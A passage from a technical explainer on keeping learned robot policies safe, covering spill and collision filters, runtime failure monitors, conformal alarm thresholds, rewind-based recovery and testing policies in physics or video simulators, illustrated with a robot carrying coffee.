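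Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the distance the filter considers. For a ten-second run with their real-robot settings, it guarantees only at least a 75% chance that this happens in no more than 56% of steps. The experiments are much stronger evidence for the filter than this guarantee. The method also becomes more cautious only after it observes an error, which may be too late if the first bad movement spills the coffee.

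### Hazards that the software can't see

A camera beside an opaque mug can't show how full the mug is. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a similar case with an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. In 50 runs with a filled bottle, a camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this error only once.

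The team then used the 50 recorded spills to choose stricter thresholds, aiming to let through about 12% of the runs that would spill. In new tests, both filters allowed a spill in 14% of runs with a filled bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration can limit spills even when a filter predicts them poorly, but the robot then refuses many safe movements.

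Extra sensors can help even if they are present only during training. In a second task, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. With a camera-only model, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of runs. When Kim and colleagues trained the model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 runs using only the ordinary camera. It still couldn't judge the temperature well, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

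A model can also discard a hazard that the camera shows. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes with the block in different places, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter using a standard world model's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The block was visible in the images but had almost no effect on the latent state.

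This filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of hazardous pushes. It accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those where the block caused the hazard. The error rate for one type of hazard can therefore be much higher than the overall rate. With a separate image network trained on safety labels, the filter gave the right answers for 86% of the pairs and accepted 2.9% of the block hazards. It also refused fewer safe pushes, 16% instead of 30%.

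### Guarantees and failure data

The collision filter calculates collisions from shapes and positions, so it doesn't need recordings of broken glasses. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those measurements. The learned filters can handle spills without a formula, but they need examples of failure. The candy filter used 150 recorded spills, and the Jenga filter used 90 recorded failures. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls filters of this kind indispensable empirical safeguards that lack strict analytic guarantees.

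A robot carrying coffee past wine glasses would probably need to check its planned motions for both collisions and spills. It would also need a fallback that passes both checks, because a movement that steadies the cup could hit a glass. Practice with cold water could supply the examples of spills, but the team should use the cup the robot will carry, since a different one could cause errors in the filter, as the M&M's bags did.

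### Where the rule comes from

All of these filters need someone to define what counts as a hazard. A person can label spills in images, but if a teacher always carries coffee around a laptop rather than over it, the demonstrations contain no example of the spill the teacher is avoiding.

Chou and colleagues, whose grid example appeared earlier, infer unstated rules from cheaper paths that the teacher did not take. To generate those paths, their software must know how the robot moves and what the teacher was trying to minimise, such as the length of the path. It sets $O(z)=1$ for a forbidden grid cell and 0 for a permitted one. The solution must satisfy

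$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstrated path}} O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper path}} O(z)\ge 1 .$$

The second condition says that a cheaper path crosses at least one forbidden cell, but not which one.

The method can allow for teachers who take a wider path than necessary by accepting demonstrations up to $1+\delta$ times as long as the shortest permitted path. Suppose the teacher's path around the laptop is 80 cm long and the direct path across it is 60 cm. If $\delta=0.2$, the shortest permitted path must be at least $80/1.2=66.7$ cm, so the direct path is forbidden. If $\delta=0.5$, the limit falls to 53.3 cm, and the teacher could have been avoiding something or just taking a wide path.

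End users can also shape the rule. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shaping* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, which learns a control barrier function from people who need not be roboticists. In a user study, participants taught a robot not to hit a person or spill coffee. Engineers don't have to write a formula for each preference, but users have to think of the hazard and teach it to the robot.

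*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter that accepts a safety rule in plain language. A user could change the rule without retraining, perhaps by asking the robot to keep the cup away from the laptop. The approach still depends on failure data, and about 90% of the 5,000 motions in its planned public dataset contain safety violations.

### When the robot has no concept of a laptop

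A person may correct a robot for a reason that the robot's model can't represent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Suppose a robot carrying coffee tracks only two features, the cup's height and its distance from the person. The person pushes the arm 20 cm sideways, away from a laptop, which also brings the cup 3 cm closer to the person. The robot may conclude that the person wants the coffee closer.

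Their method also estimates how well the known features explain what the person did. For a demonstrated path $\xi$, it uses

$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)\propto \exp\bigl(-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(\xi)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ lists the path's features, $\theta$ says how much each one matters to the person, and $\beta$ measures how well this explanation fits. If no choice of $\theta$ fits well, the estimate of $\beta$ is low and the robot learns little from the demonstration.

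For a physical correction, the method compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. In the laptop example, a push of about 3 cm would have brought the cup closer by the same amount, so the known features don't explain most of the 20 cm push. The robot should therefore avoid learning the wrong rule, but it will keep carrying coffee over the laptop until someone adds the laptop to its model.

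## Alarms during execution

A filter that screens plans in advance can block only the hazards it predicts, so a cup can still slip from the gripper during a motion that passed every check. A runtime monitor checks the policy while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong, so the robot can stop, call a person or try again.

Unlike the spill filters, the monitors below need no recordings of failures. They check for observations that differ from those in successful runs, predictions that keep changing, or a lack of progress on the task.

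### Unfamiliar observations

FAIL-Detect, the monitor in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trains a flow-matching network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. The network's output $z$ tends to be farther from zero for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones, so the monitor uses $\lVert z\rVert^2$ as its score.

Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Guessing would give 50%. Both figures use whichever of several scores did best on each task, so an engineer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. The scores sometimes relied more on whether the gripper was open or closed than on the images.

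A single image can look normal even when the change from the previous one is abnormal, for example when a needle slides in the gripper. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores short sequences. Its monitor, FoMo-FD, takes four recent images and the next four commanded actions, and learns what the camera normally shows afterwards.

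FoMo-FD was tested on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue. Using a wrist camera near the instrument's tip, it flagged 95.6% of 320 failed runs and 2 of 80 successful ones. With a fixed camera, it flagged only 46.2% of the failures. The researchers deliberately caused most of the failures, and these were easier to detect. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD flagged 98.7% of them, compared with 87.8% of the failures caused by the policy's own mistakes.

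### Predictions that keep changing

A policy that plans in chunks predicts the same future moment several times. Suppose it plans for the hand to be 30 cm from the wall in half a second. If the plan it makes one step later puts the hand 30.2 cm from the wall at that same moment, the two plans agree. If the later plan puts the hand 38 cm away, something unexpected has probably happened.

Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, measure this disagreement as

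$$d_t=\frac{1}{TD}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\bigl(\hat A_{\tau j}-\tilde A_{\tau j}\bigr)^2,$$

where $\hat A$ is the earlier plan, $\tilde A$ is the new one, $T$ is the number of time steps they share and $D$ is the number of values in each action. Over six tasks on a real two-armed robot, the monitor flagged 92% of failures and 2% of successes. In the same tests FAIL-Detect flagged 91% and 34%, although with a different score from the one that did best in its own tests. Towel folding was harder for the new monitor, which caught only half of the failures, because the policy's predictions for soft cloth vary even when all is well.

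A policy can also be uncertain at a single moment. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which samples many action chunks for the same observation and measures their entropy, which rises when the chunks scatter. Variance would be misleading because it is also large when the chunks form two tight groups, for example when half pass a vase on the left and half on the right. Entropy stays fairly low in that case.

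Neither measure will catch a policy that is consistently wrong. For example, a policy may predict the same motion toward a cup's old position at every step. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) compared monitors on simulated tasks with moved, turned or replaced objects. Its score reaches 100% if a monitor ranks every failed run above every successful one. For the π0.5 policy, FIDeL, which detects unfamiliar images, averaged 93% over 11 tasks, and STAC, an older measure of disagreement between successive predictions, averaged 66%. However, the test runs mixed familiar and changed layouts, so a monitor could score well just by detecting the change if most changed layouts led to failure.

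### No progress

A robot can stall 10 cm from a cup while the scene looks familiar and its predictions stay consistent, so STAC can miss the failure. Sentinel, a system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore runs STAC alongside a vision-language model that checks video of the run for progress on the task. Together they detected over 97% of diffusion policy failures in simulated and real tests. The vision-language model is slow, but a stalled arm, unlike one moving erratically, rarely needs an immediate response.

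How well this works depends on the model and the task. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar video monitor on their surgical tasks, it flagged about a fifth of the failures and 12 to 16% of the successes.

### Setting the threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold above which its score raises an alarm. The usual method is conformal calibration. An engineer runs the policy until it has succeeded $N$ times, notes the highest score in each successful run, and sorts these peaks from smallest to largest. To allow false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs, the engineer sets the threshold at the peak with rank

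$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 successful runs and a 10% allowance, $51\times0.9=45.9$, so the threshold is the 46th smallest peak.

If the next successful run is exchangeable with the first 50, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It causes an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is $5/51$, or 9.8%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

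The 9.8% is an average over the sets of 50 runs that the engineer might have collected. About one set in 20 would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 17%. With only ten runs, a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding even the highest peak, so no threshold can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate. FoMo-FD used 19 calibration runs, the minimum for a 5% guarantee, and set its threshold at the highest peak.

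The engineer's choice to rank whole runs also matters. Zheng and colleagues instead pool the scores from every moment of ten successful runs and allow 0.1% of them to exceed the threshold. Their robot produces 30 scores a second, so a 20-second run has 600. If the scores were independent, 45% of successful runs that long would contain at least one false alarm. High scores tend to cluster, and the measured rate was only 2%, but the calibration does not guarantee that rate. When the allowance was raised to 5%, the monitor's balanced accuracy fell from 95% to 51%, because harmless jumps between stages of a task triggered alarms.

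As with UNISafe's threshold, the conformal guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change, because a run with the cup in a new place differs from the calibration runs. FAIL-Detect still worked when a simulated camera shifted by 10 cm. But on real robots, when a towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, thresholds set under the familiar conditions sometimes made it flag nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to collect those runs by running the policy before the alarm is reliable in those conditions.

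### Unfamiliar but harmless

A policy often succeeds in new scenes, so an alarm for every unfamiliar observation would interrupt useful work. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the entropy of the actions is also high. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on observations like those in successful runs and inaccurate on others. FIPER sums each score over a short window so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

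*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a method for telling harmless surprises from failures. FIDeL divides each camera image into patches and compares them with patches from the best-matching moment in the demonstrations, so that a slow run does not count as abnormal. If enough patches differ by more than their thresholds, a vision-language model decides whether the change matters, using the current image, the matching demonstration image, a map of the suspicious areas and a description of the task. The robot should stop for a spilled cup, for example, but not for a person walking past in the background.

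| Monitor | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, both signs required | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| FIPER, either sign enough | 100% | 95% | 2% of the maximum run length |
| Rewind-IL | 92% | 2% | none |
| FIDeL | 85.8% of images | 25.2% of images | none |
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began |

The results in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. FIDeL's figures also count individual images, and a robot that stopped at every flagged image would probably interrupt most of its runs. FIDeL's language model can only cancel alarms, and it cancelled a few genuine ones.

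The two FIPER rows show how many more good runs a more sensitive alarm interrupts. Suppose 10 of 100 runs would fail. If FIPER requires both signs, it catches about 9 failures and interrupts about 32 of the 90 good runs. If either sign is enough, it catches all 10 failures but interrupts about 86 good runs, so it stops nearly every run. Römer and colleagues suggest that the second rule, with a less sensitive threshold, may still suit tasks where a failure could endanger people. With one such threshold, it flagged 93% of failures and 57% of successes.

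The figures in the table come from a threshold with no conformal guarantee for a whole run. With a threshold that has this guarantee, and with both signs required for an alarm, FIPER flagged 72% of failures and 16% of successes. The team also chose the window length and threshold type based on results on the test tasks, so FIPER could perform worse on a new task.

### How far the arm moves before the alarm

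A hand moving at 0.25 m/s travels half a metre before an alarm that comes two seconds late, and about 25 cm with FoMo-FD's average delay of 0.98 seconds. The delay varies widely between failures. On the real surgical robot, the alarm came 0.07 seconds after the gripper lost its hold on tissue but 1.58 seconds after an insertion became misaligned.

The longest average delay, 3.44 seconds, occurred when a needle started in an unfamiliar place. The simulation for that task ran at about a fifth of real speed. If the team measured the delay in wall-clock time, as their description suggests, it corresponds to about 0.7 seconds of the robot's motion.

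Computing the score also takes time. In the FAIL-Detect tests, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step because it samples 256 predictions, while FAIL-Detect took about 0.04 seconds. At 0.25 m/s, the hand moves about 36 cm while STAC computes its score and about 1 cm while FAIL-Detect does.

An engineer can use the alarm delay to set a speed limit. If alarms take a second and the nearest wine glass is 10 cm away, the hand should move towards it at less than 10 cm/s, and slower still to leave room for stopping. FIPER's timing can't be used for this calculation because FIPER measures alarm times from the start of the task, which doesn't show how long before or after the mistake the alarm came.

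A late alarm is less useful for a spill than for a slow collision, because spilled liquid cannot be recovered. FAIL-Detect's score often jumped just as a part slipped from the gripper or a hammer fell. That signal is clear, but it would come too late for a cup of coffee. A useful alarm would have to respond to a growing tilt or a loosening grip, or to a predicted spill, as the learned filters do.

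An alarm meant to let a person take over and teach the robot can also come too early. Zhao and colleagues compared takeover times in a simulated drawer task where the object to grasp lay in an unfamiliar pose. After retraining on the same number of expert actions, the policy succeeded in 42% of runs if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had taken over at step 80. When the expert takes over early, much of the demonstration covers things the policy can already do, but when the expert takes over late, they first have to undo the robot's last movements.

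One method lowers its alarm threshold after an expert reverses the robot's motion and raises it if the policy would have acted much as the expert did. This is sensible for collecting training data, but for a robot carrying hot coffee, an engineer would want to cap how high the threshold can go.

### Is it safe to stop?

A stop can spill the coffee if the arm brakes too sharply. The example cup spills when the coffee's surface leans by 14°. Stopping from 0.25 m/s within 1 cm takes a steady deceleration of 3.1 m/s², which makes the surface lean by about 18°. Stopping within 5 cm takes 0.63 m/s² and makes it lean by 3.6°. Even if the coffee overshoots to twice that angle, it stays in the cup.

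The gentler stop adds 4 cm of travel, much less than the 25 cm the hand covers during a one-second delay. Shortening the delay is usually better than braking harder, unless the hand is about to hit someone.

Freezing is also the wrong response during a pour, because the liquid keeps flowing out of a tilted cup. The robot would need to turn the cup upright before stopping, if it can do so without hitting anything. Simply stopping at every alarm would therefore be a poor fallback for a robot that pours.

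### Returning to an earlier state

Rewind-IL responds to an alarm by going back and trying again. Before the robot runs, a vision-language model uses videos of the demonstrations to select good moments to restart from, such as just after the gripper closes on an object. During a run, the software compares the policy's internal encoding of the scene with its encodings of those moments to track which one the robot passed most recently. After an alarm, the arm returns to the joint positions it had at that moment, the software discards the old plan, and the policy starts afresh. An alarm has no effect if the robot has not yet passed any of these moments.

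Zheng and colleagues ran each of their six tasks 20 times per condition. In the disturbed runs, a person nudged objects or reopened drawers until part of the task visibly failed, then stopped interfering.

| Method | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect's alarm with the same return | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL's alarm, backing up only until it clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

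Where the arm returned to mattered more than which alarm was used. When the arm backed up only until the alarm cleared, it was still on the path that had led to the failure, and success hardly improved. With the full method, successful runs averaged 1.26 returns.

The arm moves straight back to the earlier position, which was safe in these tests because nothing stood in the way. Zheng and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered workspace the robot could retrace its recent movements or use a motion planner. Retracing would avoid obstacles that have not moved, but the robot could hit a cup it has just dropped. A direct return could also spill a full cup, because moving each joint straight to its old angle does not keep the hand level on the way.

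The method returns the arm to a familiar pose but does not restore the objects in the scene. Disturbances such as a person reopening a drawer left the task possible, because the robot could close the drawer again. After a spill, the robot would return to a familiar pose and try to pour from a cup that may be half empty. The method does not check the state of the scene before returning the arm, and Zheng and colleagues list such a check as future work.

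## Rehearsing a policy in simulation before it runs

A runtime alarm can sound only once the real arm is moving. In a simulator, a policy can tip a full cup or reach for someone's hand without hurting anybody, and software can count these failures. TAIL-Safe used simulation this way for 500 runs per task, and LIBERO-PRO did so for tests with moved objects. The accuracy of the count depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, and an engineer needs some real runs to check that.

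### Calibrating a fluid simulator with real pours

Accurate simulations of flowing liquid are slow and need precise measurements. In *Adaptable Pouring*, López Guevara, Taylor and colleagues (2017) instead used a fast approximation from video games. The simulator, NVIDIA FleX, represents water as particles and moves them according to simple rules about their positions. Its settings don't correspond to physical quantities such as viscosity, so the team had to search for settings that made simulated spills match real ones.

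A robot arm poured 200 g of water 32 times at various speeds and final angles, and the researchers weighed what missed the receiving cup. They used 28 pours for calibration and kept four for checking. In its simplest form, calibration finds the settings $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{28}\lvert r_i-s_i(\theta)\rvert,$$

where $r_i$ is the fraction of the water spilled in real pour $i$ and $s_i(\theta)$ is the fraction of particles that miss the cup in the simulated version. If the arm spills 20 g of the 200 g and 300 of 2,000 particles miss, that pour adds $|0.10-0.15|=0.05$ to the total. The formula penalises underestimates and overestimates equally, although an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake.

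The team adjusted two settings, the number of particles and how strongly they cling together. Trying a 10 by 10 grid of settings took 2,800 simulated pours of about 25 seconds each, or 19 hours if run one after another. Another method needed only 108 pours. It fitted a smooth surface to the measured spills to estimate the results of pours that nobody had made, and then tested each new pair of settings on a single random pour.

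The researchers then brought in three new cups. The software could choose how fast to tilt the pouring container and how far to one side to hold it. They compared three ways of choosing:

- The software planned in simulation, and the robot poured once.
- The robot poured 15 times without simulation, and the software used each weighed spill to choose the next pour.
- The robot also poured 15 times, but the software started from the simulator's predictions.

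With the easiest cup, using real pours alone led to the least spilling on average. With the hardest cup, combining simulated and real pours led to the least spilling. The differences for the third cup were not statistically significant.

López Guevara and colleagues plot predicted and measured spillage for the four check pours but don't state the average error. Those pours used the calibration cup, so they don't show how accurate the predictions were for the new cups. The results with the hardest cup suggest that the simulator could distinguish better pours from worse ones, which is possible even if every predicted amount is wrong.

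The method also needs the shape of each container, and it assumes that the liquid behaves as it did during calibration. A simulator calibrated on water could mispredict how soup pours, or how water pours when a learned policy tilts the cup much faster than in any calibration pour.

### Finding what caused a simulated spill

A simulator can repeat a failed pour with one condition changed. Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues at the University of Bremen (*Robot pouring*, 2025) used this to work out why a simulated arm spilled marbles. They varied the containers and their fill levels, and learned from the results which variables affect which others. They then used neural networks to estimate the probability of a spill under any combination of conditions.

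In simplified form, the actual value $x$ of a variable, rather than some other value $x'$, caused a particular spill if

$$P(\text{spill}\mid do(x),w)>P(\text{spill}\mid do(x'),w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the other conditions of that pour, and $do(x)$ means deliberately setting the variable to $x$ rather than observing that it had that value.

Suppose the arm spills while pouring into a glass 5 cm wide, and the model had estimated an 80% chance of a spill. If only the width changes, the estimate falls to 40% for a 6 cm glass, 15% for 7 cm and 8% for 8 cm. The narrow glass therefore counts as a cause. To suggest a remedy, the software picks the value closest to the original that brings the probability below a threshold. It would suggest the 6 cm glass for a threshold of 50%, and the 8 cm glass for 10%.

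Maldonado and colleagues tested these suggestions in simulation. *The Role of Real-World Data in Evaluating Causal Bayesian Networks* (2026) warns that causal relations learned in simulation can fail on a real robot. Marbles, like the rice in the earlier pouring test, can't reveal spills caused by sloshing.

### Generating what the cameras would see

A physics simulator needs a model of every object in the scene, and such models are hard to build for cloth, liquids or a human hand. A video model learns from recordings instead. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to simulate a two-armed robot. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict future camera images from the current ones and a sequence of planned robot poses. The model generates the views from all four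 cameras as tiles of a single image, which helps keep them consistent.

To rehearse a policy, the software gives it an instruction and real images of the starting scene. The policy plans a second of motion, the video model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses them to plan its next motion. After eight seconds of video, a person judges whether the robot completed the task.

The researchers tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, all pick-and-place tasks. Across the study, they ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low.

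The researchers also tested altered scenes. An image editor changed the overhead photograph, another version of Veo 2 filled in the other three views, and the team recreated the scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the video model predicted that extra toys would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth on the table would hurt it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt it most. The results of the real trials largely matched this ranking. The generated videos also showed why unfamiliar objects were a problem. For example, when the instruction was to move a pink brush, the arm reached for a banana.

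The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but across only four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The team also measured how badly the model misranked the conditions. For each condition, they looked at the others that the model had ranked on the wrong side of it and took the largest difference in real success. These differences averaged 0.06, which is the value that a single swapped pair would give if its real success rates were 12 percentage points apart.

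None of the four changes moved the target object outside its usual range. The ordinary tests did vary object positions, but in scenes similar to the training data. The study is therefore weak evidence about object positions outside the demonstrated region.

### Hazards that reappeared on the real robot

Choromanski and colleagues looked for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. They left out requests such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate check can reject those without running the policy.

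The generated videos showed hazards that nobody had programmed into the simulator. In one, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it, which could break the screen. The robot behaved the same way when the team staged both scenes with real props.

The team describes examples but does not say how many scenes it tried or how many predicted hazards did not occur in the real tests. More tests of the same kind would not reveal hazards that the videos missed, because the team tested only behaviour that looked dangerous on video. If a video wrongly showed the gripper passing safely beside a hand, the team would have had no reason to stage that scene.

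Dangerous situations can be staged fairly safely for a real robot. The physical tests in *HazardArena* (2026) used an unplugged power strip, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. A supervisor kept an emergency stop within reach.

The video model simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Eight seconds of video is also too short for many tasks.

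Newer video models generate longer rollouts. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each to compare eight policies. The scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot results. The comparison took 100 hours on one graphics processor, or about 86 seconds per rollout. *ProWorld* (2026) generates the robot's state along with the video, and its training includes failed actions. It reports a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

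Jeon and colleagues replaced the human judge with a vision-language model that scores progress from 0 to 5. If an object vanishes because of an error in the video, the score still counts the policy's progress up to that point. This is fair for comparing skill, but it leaves out any collision that would have happened later.

Unlike Veo, some video models overestimate how well a policy will perform. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although that comparison used only five real runs per task and policy. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that competing models often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the robot's actions were poor. An engineer therefore can't correct every video model by adding the same number of points to its predicted success rate.

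### Predicting failure from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method that predicts a policy's success rate without simulating any motion. RoboART edits photographs of ordinary starting scenes and measures how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy.

For each change, such as adding a person or recolouring the table, an image editor alters 100 photographs. A vision-language model picks the best of four attempts at each edit, or rejects them all. The software then runs the policy's image encoder on each edited photograph and compares the encoding $\phi$ with the encodings $\phi_i$ of ordinary training images:

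$$d_i=1-\frac{\phi\cdot\phi_i}{\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\phi_i\rVert}.$$

The distance between two encodings is 0 when they point in the same direction. The software averages this distance over the five or ten nearest training images and flags the photograph if the average exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of photographs it does not flag.

The software sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs it flags matches the policy's failure rate in ordinary runs. Both policies in the test succeeded in about 65% of ordinary runs, so the software flags about 35% of ordinary photographs. If it then flags 90 of 100 edited photographs, it predicts a 10% success rate. This assumes that unfamiliar scenes and failures go together, but the most unusual 35% of ordinary scenes may not be the ones where the policy fails.

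The assumption worked fairly well in more than 500 real grasping trials with twelve kinds of change. For a policy that combined diffusion with a motion planner, the average error was 10 percentage points and the rank correlation between predicted and real results was 0.8. For an ordinary diffusion policy, the error was 19 points and the rank correlation was 0.7.

RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would affect a policy much more than having a person stand close to the table. The height change cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. The effect of height would have been hard to guess, because the policy had been trained with objects all over the table.

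Majumdar and colleagues say errors of up to 19 points are roughly what to expect from measuring each success rate in about 20 trials. This is plausible for the first policy but less so for the second. If the true success rate is 50%, a measurement from 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average.

The team also used the predictions to choose what to teach next. They collected about 100 more training motions under each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. Success under those conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level.

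RoboART can't detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a heavier object, and it looks only at the start of a run. Because it doesn't predict motion, it can't distinguish a harmless miss from a collision. If a policy's encoding barely changes when a cup is moved, the edited photograph will look familiar and RoboART will predict success, even though the arm may reach for the cup's old position.

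### When the simulator is extrapolating too

If a cup is in a position that was missing from the policy's training data, that position may also be missing from the simulator's training data. This is especially likely if both were trained on recordings from the same laboratory. The simulator may then show a safe motion when the real one would be dangerous.

Video models seem particularly likely to make this mistake, because most robot recordings show successes. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that a model combines what usually happens in a scene with what the robot's action implies:

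$$p(\text{video}\mid\text{scene, action})\propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video}\mid\text{scene})\;p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video}\mid\text{scene, action}).$$

Suppose the odds of a clean delivery over a spill are 20 to 1 based on the scene alone, and a badly tilted wrist multiplies the odds of a spill by 5. The odds of a clean delivery are then 4 to 1, so 80% of the generated videos show no spill.

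Yang and colleagues tested 12 model configurations with actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly, letting go early or tilting the wrist. One model scored 48.7 out of 100 for showing the failure. After further training on mostly successful robot motions, that score fell to 23.1. Its score for completing ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92, so a test using only those tasks would have missed the decline.

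In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven video models at the edge of the region where a policy works. They used a physics simulator to find pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then had the models predict the difference. The models underestimated it in 400 of 420 comparisons. When the scenes differed in an object's position, even the best model identified the harder scene only 68.5% of the time.

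In one pair, turning a bottle by 20° cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven video models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. The benchmark deliberately selected abrupt changes, so its results aren't representative of video models' errors in general. It also compared the predictions with results from a simulator rather than a real robot. But an engineer deciding where a robot may run needs to know about such changes.

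One possible safeguard is to check whether a predicted video matches the commands that produced it. *SC3-Eval* (2026) uses a model that both predicts video from actions and infers actions from video. If the commands moved the arm left and the inferred actions move it right, the prediction is unreliable. This check could catch errors in the arm's predicted motion, but it might miss a glass that stays upright after the arm hits it, because the arm's motion would still match the commands.

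### Ranking policies and predicting a rare hazard

The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies. A good ranking is much weaker evidence about whether any of the policies is safe. Suppose three policies cause collisions in 1%, 2% and 4% of real runs, and a simulator predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but every prediction is ten times too low. Someone could use these predictions to pick the safest policy and still be badly misled about whether it was safe enough to run.

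Rare hazards are also sensitive to small errors in the simulator. Let $p$ be the real hazard rate, $s$ the share of hazardous runs in which the simulator shows the hazard, and $f$ the share of safe runs in which it shows a hazard that would not really occur. The simulated hazard rate is then

$$q=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If $p=0.5\%$, $s=50\%$ and $f=1\%$, the simulator shows a hazard in 1.245% of runs. A million simulated runs would measure this number very precisely, but it is still about two and a half times the real rate. An engineer could use the second formula to correct it, but the answer depends heavily on $f$:

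| Assumed value of $f$ | Estimated real hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.90% |
| 1.0% | 0.50% |
| 1.2% | 0.09% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in $f$ can cut the estimate here by more than 80%, though it would hardly matter when comparing success rates of 40% and 60%. Measuring $f$ to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence would take nearly 10,000 safe real runs, each paired with a simulated one. That is about six times the number of real trials in the Veo study, and the result would apply only to similar scenes.

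The simulated hazards can still help an engineer decide which scenes to stage with a soft mannequin and a cup of cold water. In this example, one in five would be real, which is a good rate for that purpose.

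## How to test a learned motion at untrained positions

Simulation can suggest which scenes deserve a real test, but eventually the arm has to carry a cup to a place nobody demonstrated. Many dangerous motions are already visible in the plan, so an engineer should look for them there before the motors turn. A sensible order is:

1. Write down the range of positions the robot will face, the hazards and the number of runs.
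2. Choose test positions inside the demonstrated region, at its edge and outside it.
3. Generate the planned trajectory for every position without moving the arm.
4. Refuse any plan that breaks a limit on joint angles, speed, clearance or tilt.
5. Run the surviving plans slowly, with harmless contents.
6. Run them at full speed.

Steps 1 and 3, testing outside the demonstrated region, and checking plans for collisions are based on published practice. Checking a plan's tilt, starting with slow runs, and the order of the steps are inferences from the failures in earlier sections.

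The sequence works best for a movement primitive because it supplies the whole path in advance. With a camera-driven policy, steps 3 and 4 cover only the first chunk of actions, so simulated runs and a filter that checks each new chunk have to cover the rest.

### Writing the test plan

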